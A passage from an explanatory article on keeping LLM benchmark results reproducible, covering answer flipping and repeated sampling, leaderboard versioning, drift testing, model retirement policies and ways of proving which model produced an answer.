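If about 50 answers also flip between the two September runs, the number of flips since March is no higher than usual. If only 15 flip, the system now answers many questions differently than it did in March, even though its total score fell by only two points. The two runs should cover similar times of day, in case the provider's service varies with traffic.

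Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to stop the flipping, unless the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves at that setting. The change reduces noise, but it also changes what the evaluator is measuring. In one of Miller's examples, a model's average chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is two-thirds at the normal temperature. At 0 the model always gives its more likely answer, and its score rises to three-quarters.

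Repeated sampling is a better solution. Asking each question *K* times and averaging the marks divides the variance caused by flipping by *K*. This is the only variance that matters when comparing A with itself on a fixed set of questions. Asking 500 questions 16 times on each date gives 8,000 answers per date, so it detects a one-point shift about as well as asking 7,800 questions once.

Repeats help less when the evaluator wants to know which of two models is generally better, because the result also depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark. In another of Miller's examples, an evaluator using a 198-question benchmark can detect a gap between two models as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question, or 7.5 points with ten. If flipping were the only source of error, ten answers would reduce the smallest detectable gap to about 4.2 points. Wang found that on most benchmarks,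 flipping adds more uncertainty to comparisons than the choice of questions does, so repeats are usually worth the money.

An evaluator needs to repeat the runs on both dates to get the full benefit. If A ran once in March and 16 times in September, the margin on its change would shrink only from 2.8 points to 2.0, because repeating the September run doesn't reduce the chance variation in the single March run. With 16 runs on each date, the margin would be 0.7.

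### Leaderboards that mix dates

Leaderboards usually add one model at a time, so two neighbouring scores may come from tests run months apart. When maintainers change the test, they have to decide what to do with the existing scores.

The cleanest solution is to rerun everything. Google did this in July 2026, when it moved Android Bench to a different testing framework with a newer version of its agent. Lopez-Latorre (2026), in *Evolving how LLMs are measured for Android*, reports that scores shifted slightly after the rerun and promises to archive the old ones. Google also kept the list short by archiving six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B, on the day it added eight new ones, according to the benchmark's changelog.

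The archive prevents the serious mistake of comparing scores from different versions of the benchmark. Claude Fable 5 led the July leaderboard with 84.5. In November, its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 22.7 on version 2.0. The new version is almost certainly much harder, but someone who put the two scores in one table would conclude that Anthropic had made its model much worse.

Artificial Analysis changes its tests more often. It combines nine of them into an Intelligence Index with its own version number, and its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists what changed in each version, with dates. The company has retired several tests, including MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro. It has also had to replace judge models that their providers withdrew, so its scoring depends partly on when other companies retire their models.

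In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the judges for three tests and updated a fourth. It moved all its published scores to the new version at once. Most models gained or lost less than a point on the index, but one, Muse Spark 1.2, gained 2.7. If Artificial Analysis had used the new judges only for new models, a new model could have risen a few places because of the judges alone. In November it regraded all models' saved answers to a physics test after the test's developers improved the grading. Regrading costs much less than a rerun, but the answers still date from the earlier run, so the index's version number identifies the tests and graders but not when each model was tested.

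In the index's test of office work, judges compare pairs of submissions, and each model gets an Elo rating, which rises when it wins and falls when it loses. New models can shift the ratings of existing ones, so Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating for the index on the day it adds the model. This keeps old index scores from changing every week, but two models added six months apart have ratings based on different sets of opponents.

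Epoch AI's benchmarking hub combines its own runs with results from developers and other leaderboards, and lists the source of each result. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond and publishes logs for most of its own tests. The error bars in the hub's main chart cover one standard error in each direction, or about a 68% range, so two bars that barely miss each other are weaker evidence of a difference than they would be with 95% ranges. Epoch AI says it plans to link each run to the exact revision of its test code.

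Maintainers also need a rule for choosing among repeated results. Sarkar had tested some combinations of model and prompt more than once and tried two reasonable ways of choosing which result to keep. The choice changed the results of four of the eight models and moved the study's main percentage by seven points. Sarkar also tested the ranking's stability by repeatedly drawing a new random selection of prompts and ranking the models again. The worst model stayed last 99% of the time, but each of the top two kept its place only 68% of the time. Sarkar recommends publishing the rule and treating the ranking as a record of a particular date.

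A leaderboard that can't rerun everything could at least show a test date in each row and rerun the current leader whenever a new model comes within a few points of it. Rerunning one fixed open-weight model with each batch would show whether the test had shifted. Maintainers should also publish the results for each question, as Wang recommends, because the uncertainty of a gap between two models depends on how similar their mistakes are, which can't be worked out from a single error bar for each model. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired calculation to tables with more than two models, which also requires question-level results.

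Even a careful maintainer can't always follow these rules. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published version 4.1 of its index in June, Claude Fable 5 led by four points but was unavailable, so nobody could have rerun it that day to check its score.

### Claims that a model got worse

Users often say that a hosted model has got worse since its release. To test the claim, an evaluator needs old answers from the same snapshot to the same questions. Only saved answers remain from the old model, so the evaluator can't interleave its runs with runs of the new one, which makes a control especially important.

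Suppose, again with invented figures, that A's score has fallen by 2.0 points since March and that the score of the control, a fixed open-weight model, has risen by 0.6. The best estimate of A's own change is the difference between the two, −2.6 points. If the control's answers flip as often as A's, the margin grows from 2.8 points to about 3.9, because both changes are uncertain. The evaluator can reduce the added uncertainty by running the control many times on both dates.

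The website aistupidlevel.info collects this kind of history continuously. According to its *How we test AI models and detect drift*, it gives each model the same tasks on a fixed schedule, with seven attempts at every coding task every four hours, and compares the results with that model's own past results. It bases its 95% ranges on how much each model's results vary from run to run, which is the right measure for this question. It keeps only the median of the seven attempts, which protects the score from one unlucky answer but could hide an intermittent fault that spoils three of the seven.

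Evaluators should also choose the benchmark before looking at the results. If someone checks 20 unrelated benchmarks for a drop at the 5% level, they should expect about one false alarm on average, even if the model hasn't changed. A user who reports only the task on which they noticed a drop makes the same mistake. The fair test is to collect new answers after the complaint, on questions the evaluator chose without knowing how the model had done on them.

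### Trend lines

Charts of AI progress usually plot scores against each model's release date, but the tests may have been run much later, or over several years as the software changed. An error of two points in one old score hardly affects a line that rises by 60 points. A change that affects all newer models is more serious. For example, if testers introduced a more lenient judge in March and used it for all newer models, the higher scores would look like a jump in progress.

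To keep scores comparable when its test changes, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures some models under both versions. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January 2026 METR revised its tasks, increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and moved to different evaluation software (METR, 2026). It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models, and every estimate changed somewhat.

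METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists the original series, which covers models from 2019 to November 2025, separately from the current one. The 14 models in both series let readers separate the effect of the new test from real progress. Joining the last point of the old series to the first point of the new one would mix the two. A reader should compare slopes within each series, or use the 14 shared models to adjust one series to the other.

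FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that updated scores would follow. The completed audit corrected 42% of the problems. Scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements. Epoch AI produced corrected scores for only a selection of notable older models.

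A trend line that used old scores for old models and corrected scores for new ones would rise too steeply. Epoch AI's index of overall AI capability, which combines 59 benchmarks, treats the two versions of FrontierMath as separate tests. If a model has scores on both, only the corrected one counts. For models with only the old score, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes dividing that score by the highest score possible given the faulty problems. In the three easier tiers, 43% of the original problems had errors, so the highest possible score was 57%. A model that scored 40% therefore gets 40/57, or about 70%. This assumes that no model could get credit on a faulty problem, which is reasonable for difficult mathematics but would not be for multiple-choice questions.

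The index also takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company. It keeps versions released on different days separate, including the GPT-4o snapshots. Taking the highest score makes sense for estimating a model's best performance, but it favours models that evaluators have tested more often, since each extra test is another chance of a lucky result. This method is unsuitable for detecting drift, because a later, lower score would never replace an earlier high one.

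### Paying for reruns

The cost of a rerun varies widely between models. In the November results for Android Bench, one pass through the 30 tasks cost about $5 with GPT 6 Luna and $1,575 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. A single pass for all 17 models would cost about $5,900, and the five passes that Google uses would cost about $29,000. Almost half of that would go on the two Claude models at the top. METR says it may skip some releases because its capacity is limited, so requiring it to rerun every old model for each new one would leave it less time to test new models.

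Evaluators can save money by rerunning only the models that a claim depends on. If B appears to beat A by four points, A needs a rerun, but a model 30 points behind doesn't. The cheap tests for changes in a served model can also help evaluators decide when to rerun it. If one shows a lasting change in A since March, the March score needs checking before anyone uses it again. A test that finds no change is less useful, because these tests can miss changes that affect only certain questions.

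Rerunning a random sample of the questions costs even less, but it detects only large changes. If 100 of the 500 questions were rerun and 10% of the answers flipped between right and wrong, the margin of error on the change in A's score would be about six points. A sample of that size is enough to reveal that a new answer format has broken the scoring script, but not to confirm a four-point lead.

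The cost of an open-weight control depends on who runs it. Running Android Bench once on the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost about $10. But if another company hosts the model, the control may change. Artificial Analysis avoids this by running its own copy, which for this model takes four of NVIDIA's GB200 chips. An evaluator with less money could use a much smaller open-weight model, as long as that model gets enough questions right for a change in the test to affect its score.

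It makes sense to spend part of the budget on extra runs of A in March, before there is a B to compare it with. Doing two or three shows how often A's answers flip between runs and makes every later comparison more precise. If the provider retires A in the summer, the evaluator won't be able to do those runs in September.

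## Keeping a model available and unchanged

An evaluator can rerun model A in September only if the provider still offers it. Package registries such as npm normally keep old versions permanently, so the removal of left-pad shocked developers. Providers of hosted models routinely retire old snapshots, and Anthropic and Google have often retired theirs just over a year after release.

### How much notice providers give

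OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image generators and for specialised variants, such as its Codex models for programming. OpenAI may give as little as two weeks' notice for models with "preview" in their names. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On its cloud platform, Google announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access to the old model a month before that date.

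| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available | 6 months | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| OpenAI, specialised variants and image generators | 3 months | `gpt-image-2`: notice on 10 November 2026, shutdown on 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI, previews | As little as 2 weeks | `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`: notice on 5 November 2026, shutdown on 1 February 2027 |
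| Anthropic, publicly released | 60 days | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
| Google Cloud, stable | Depends on the next stable version | `gemini-2.0-flash-001`: release on 5 February 2025, retirement on 1 June 2026 |

Google's rule about new access could hinder replication. The original evaluator can use the model until the last day, but an outside team that wants to check the result may already be unable to get access.

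OpenAI has recently given less notice than it promises. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and the two remaining GPT-4o snapshots would leave the API three months later, on 14 January 2027. Its policy promises at least six months' notice for general-purpose models such as these. The policy allows a faster timeline for "safety or compliance concerns", but OpenAI hasn't cited any for these models. The technology site Digital Matters also noticed the shortfall and found no explanation (*The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14*, 2026). Two weeks before the October announcement, OpenAI had given users of GPT-5.1 the full six months' notice.

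Tschisgale and Wulff used one of these snapshots, `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, for their three-month series of physics scores. After 14 January nobody will be able to check whether the pattern holds on a second problem. OpenAI's list includes only the dated snapshots, with no information on what will happen to the aliases `gpt-4o` and `gpt-4.1`. They will probably return errors, but an evaluator whose program still calls one of them should check the model name in the replies.

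A customer's fine-tuned model stops working on the same day as its base model. From 6 January 2027, OpenAI's customers will also be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform, so other researchers will have no way to rebuild a model like the fine-tuned one in Venugopal and colleagues' bandgap study.

Anthropic also publishes a date before which it doesn't expect to retire each active model. The date is 17 February 2027 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9 November 2027 for Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic calls these dates tentative, but they help with planning because its notice periods have become short. Two notices in the first half of 2025 gave users about six months, but each of the six since December 2025 has given 60 to 62 days. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unavailable on Anthropic's API on 30 November 2026, so evaluators can no longer compare it with Sonnet 4.6 there. Haiku 4.5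 is still available, but its earliest retirement date passed in October, so its users can now count on only 60 days' notice.

An evaluator who tests in March and again in September needs the old model to stay available for about six months. Anthropic's minimum is shorter than that, and OpenAI's is just about long enough, although GPT-4o users got only half that minimum.

Published shutdown dates are not always reliable. As of August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed two for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, 26 March and 23 October. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that the model was already unavailable when OpenAI's email gave the October date. In July, a user in the same thread listed the models that still had no end date, including GPT-4.1 and the two later GPT-4o snapshots, and warned that the list might change before the end of the year. OpenAI also changes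 its policy. In August its three-month minimum applied only to specialised variants, and by November it also covered image generators. An evaluator's program can retrieve a model's `shutdown_date`, where one exists, from OpenAI's API and save it with each run.

The retirement date also depends on where the evaluator uses the model. According to an answer on Microsoft Learn, Azure's retirement date for `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` was 31 March 2026 for standard deployments and 1 October for several other types. OpenAI's own API will have served it for months longer. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed Claude service also set their own dates. An evaluator who loses a snapshot on one platform may find it on another, though with a different serving stack. People who had tested GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app had the least time. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave the app on 13 February,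 with no change to the API at that point.

A model can also stay available while the old way of calling it stops working. Version 2026-10-21 of Anthropic's API rejects any request that sets `temperature`, `top_p` or `top_k`. Earlier versions reject unusual values of these settings only for Claude 4.7 and later models and for Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator who tested Claude Opus 4.6 at temperature 0 in March can therefore repeat the run only through an older version of the API. The evaluation record should list the API version separately.

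### Studies that lost their models

Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, measured how much published research depends on models that disappear. They searched the biomedical database PubMed for studies that had applied a named language model. They used GPT-4o to extract the model names from the abstracts, and two people who checked a sample of 50 found the extraction 96.2% accurate. They kept the 50 most common models and looked up when each had retired or would retire.

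This left 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within the next two years. Only 2.9% of all mentions were of models already retired, but the share was much higher for a few models. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a third appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Every paper on GPT-5 counts towards the 41.6%, because OpenAI is shutting the model down 16 months after its release.

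The 41.6% figure is now out of date. Wolfrath and colleagues' table lists no retirement date for GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, which was correct when they checked in July 2026. The two models account for 1,426 papers in the table. Counting all of them would raise the share to 58%, but papers from before mid-January 2025 don't meet the two-year test. If those papers make up about a quarter of the 1,426, judging by the growth of this literature, the new share is about 54%.

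These figures measure how many studies will become impossible to repeat exactly, not how many are wrong. They leave out papers that named only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", because Wolfrath and colleagues couldn't match those names to a model. Those papers are even harder to repeat. Wolfrath and colleagues ran their own extraction on `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` through Azure, so their study will soon be impossible to repeat exactly too.

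Model retirement is only one obstacle to repeating a study, and reruns by Angermeir and colleagues suggest that it isn't the main one. Only five of the 18 studies they tried to repeat would run. Six of the 18 had missing files, six had package version problems, five had faulty code and five relied on retired models.

Three of the five studies that used retired models were among the 13 that wouldn't run. Each of the three also had another problem, such as faulty code or an outside service that had changed. The other ten failed for reasons unrelated to retirement, so access to the old models alone might not have made any of the 13 run.

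In the other two studies, part of the experiment could not be repeated because models had been retired. One study had tested whether a model summarises code better when the prompt includes facts about the program. Most of that work used `code-davinci-002`, which OpenAI has withdrawn. Of the study's three models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo remained, and Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version of it themselves. In their reruns, the method still helped slightly with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP programs worse. The original finding may have been true only of the older models, which can no longer be tested.

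At least four of Angermeir and colleagues' five reruns can no longer be repeated either, because they used `gpt-3.5-turbo-0125` or `gpt-4-0613`, and OpenAI's shutdown date for both was 23 October 2026.

A company that hosts other developers' models can withdraw them much faster. Sarkar lost access to ten of fifteen models, three on 16 June 2026, five days after the measurements ended, and seven on 15 July. All fifteen were open models, so the weights of those ten did not disappear with the service.

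### Keeping a copy of the weights

Evaluation comes closest to ordinary version pinning when the evaluator downloads the model's weights, because the evaluator can then do all three jobs of a lockfile. The hash of each file records the version, keeping a copy lets the evaluator load that version again, and comparing hashes before a run shows whether the files have changed. A container can pin the inference software in the same way.

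Storing a model's files is easier than running the model. Weights in a 16-bit format take two bytes per parameter, so the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, one of the models that Sarkar lost, would take up about 24 gigabytes and fit on a laptop's disk. The largest model in the study, a Mistral model with 675 billion parameters, would need about 1.35 terabytes, which still fits on one inexpensive disk, but running it takes a server with many expensive chips.

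The evaluator should keep a copy of the weights even if they are available online, since a developer can withdraw a download, as left-pad's author withdrew his package. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend archiving the weights in a permanent repository alongside the paper. Some licences may not allow this, but the paper can still give the weights' hashes.

Even if a model's files stay the same, its answers can vary with the chips it runs on and the batch size. In ten years the original chips may be hard to find, and newer ones could give slightly different results.

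An evaluator who rents the same open-weight model from a host loses most of these advantages. The host holds the files, so the evaluator cannot hash them, and Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring suggests that some hosts change what they serve. Hosts may also give less notice before removing a model than the developers of closed models do. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, normally announces a removal 14 days ahead. It takes the model off its control panel seven days before the removal date, and after that date every request to the model returns an error.

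The evaluator can still move the model if a host drops it. Another host may offer it, or the evaluator can rent only the chips and load an archived copy of the weights. Renting chips is a reasonable compromise for anyone who can't afford the hardware, because the evaluator still chooses the files and software and can check both against the recorded hashes.

How useful this is depends on what the study is about. A hospital team that needs a model to extract diagnoses from X-ray reports can choose an open-weight one, and Wolfrath and colleagues cite evidence that such models can match closed ones on this kind of task, but a team testing how well GPT-6 Astra reads X-ray reports has to use GPT-6 Astra. Commercial models accounted for 77.7% of the mentions in the biomedical study and open-weight models for 12.2%. Some of the researchers who used commercial models could probably have used open-weight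 ones.

### Closed models after retirement

OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity so they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. It gives no price on its retirement page and refers interested customers to its sales team. This could suit a company that has built a product around one model. It is less useful for a benchmark, because only the paying customer can rerun the test to check the result.

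In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all publicly released models, and of all future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. It still retires old models from its API because of the expense. According to a passage quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models.

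In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz praised the promise as going beyond anything at other AI labs, but wanted practical ways to keep some access to the old models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists limits on research among the drawbacks of retiring a model. The company hopes to make past models publicly available again, but has set no date.

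The promise means evaluators may be able to rerun a benchmark on a retired model someday, but it doesn't give them a way to do so. If Anthropic did bring back an old model, outsiders couldn't check that it was the same one. If Anthropic published a hash of the weights before retiring the model, an independent auditor could later check the loaded files against it. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights.

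Researchers have asked for more lasting access to models since at least 2024. Sarkar cites Johnson and Obradovich, who could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew `text-davinci-003`. Readers could still inspect the data and code, but nobody could repeat the step that produced the data.

If the main expense is keeping many models ready at all times, a developer might be able to offer researchers cheaper access by loading an old model for a few days each year. Researchers would submit their questions in advance, and the developer would run them all together. Unlike chatbot users, researchers running a benchmark don't need answers within seconds.

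### What to do before a shutdown

A retirement notice gives the evaluator a last chance to collect evidence. Saved answers make later rescoring possible, as Sarkar's did, but they can't answer a question that nobody asked while the model was running. The evaluator should therefore use the remaining weeks to:

- repeat the benchmark several times with the original settings, to measure how often answers flip between right and wrong;
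- run any other benchmarks that a later comparison is likely to need;
- test at least one model that will remain available, on the same questions and in the same weeks;
- if the retiring model is a judge, have both it and its replacement mark the same set of answers.

Testing a model that will remain gives the evaluator a link between the old model and later ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that model A retires in July. In June the evaluator tests A and a third model, C, on the same 500 questions, and C leads by 3 points. In September B leads C by 3 points. The estimated gap between B and A is

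(B − C in September) + (C − A in June) = 3 + 3 = 6 points.

If each gap has a margin of error of 4.1 points and the two vary independently, the margin on the total is √(4.1² + 4.1²), or about 5.8 points. That is barely small enough for the evaluator to conclude that B is better. A direct comparison with the same total gap would have had a margin of about 4.1 points. If C is retired too, the evaluator would need a second link, which would widen the margin again.

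The calculation also assumes that C stayed the same from June to September. The safest choice for C is an open-weight model that the evaluator holds. If C is a hosted model, any change to it in that period would directly affect the estimate for A.

### Proving which model answered

Statistical tests can't prove which model produced a response if the provider is determined to hide a change, so proof has to come from inside the provider's systems.

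Ristea and Mavroudis describe one way to produce it, called attestation. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, including the people who run it. It also uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The process would work roughly like this:

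1. The provider loads the weights, the inference software and the settings into the protected area.
2. The hardware computes hashes of what the provider has loaded.
3. The program in the protected area creates a secret key, which never leaves it, and a public key.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the public key, using another key that the chip's maker built in.
5. The evaluator checks the chip maker's signature and saves the hashes.
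6. The program signs each reply with its secret key, and the evaluator checks that signature against the public key in the report.

If the hashes in September match those from March, the evaluator knows that the same weights, software and settings produced the answers, without seeing the weights. npm does a similar check when it compares a package's hash with the one in the lockfile. But a lockfile also records where to download the package, whereas a signed report doesn't help anyone get a model after the provider retires it.

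The evaluator still has to trust the chip's maker, and trust the provider to set up the system correctly. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, attestation gives no protection against a provider that controls the whole attestation system. Their main objection is that deploying it on a large service would require suitable hardware, a lot of engineering and a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI models. Outsiders can't do any of this without the provider's help.

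The report also covers only what the provider loads into the protected area. The provider could change a safety filter or hidden instruction that it applies elsewhere without changing the hashes. If it put everything inside, the evaluator could have too many sets of hashes to interpret without help. For `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, there would be more than a hundred sets to compare if each system fingerprint that OpenAI returned stood for a separate configuration, and the evaluator would need OpenAI to explain which differences mattered.

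Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusted hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, similar to a hash, that ties the provider to one set of weights. It then sends each reply with a proof that those weights produced it. The evaluator can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. The evaluator still has to trust the mathematics and the software that implements it, and needs some reason to believe that the committed weights belong to the named model.

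The drawback is that proving a pass through a model takes far more computing than the pass itself. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported that proving one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters took just under 15 minutes, while the pass takes a fraction of a second. Checking the proof took only seconds. Later methods may be faster, but the largest hosted models are also many times bigger. A provider could more plausibly prove a small random sample of its replies than all of them, but it must not be able to predict which replies the evaluator will pick.

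TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues proposed in 2025, needs much less computation but requires the checker to have the model's weights. For every 32 tokens the model generates, the host records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer and packs them into 258 bytes. The checker runs the finished reply through their own copy of the model and compares the values, with some tolerance for rounding. Checking is faster than generating the reply because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text at once. In their tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision, without any false alarms.

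That tolerance makes TOPLOC better suited to language models than an ordinary hash, which would change with every rounding difference. However, the check shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A dishonest host could generate the reply with a cheaper model and then run the right model over it once to produce the record. To catch this, the checker would also have to test whether the right model was likely to generate those words.

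TOPLOC suits an evaluator who rents an open-weight model and has a copy of the weights but can't afford to run the whole benchmark on it. The evaluator could check a few dozen replies and leave the rest to the host. For a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights could check the replies, so attestation is more practical. Either way, the host has to agree to produce the records, and the evaluator should ask for them before the first run because nobody can add them to old replies.
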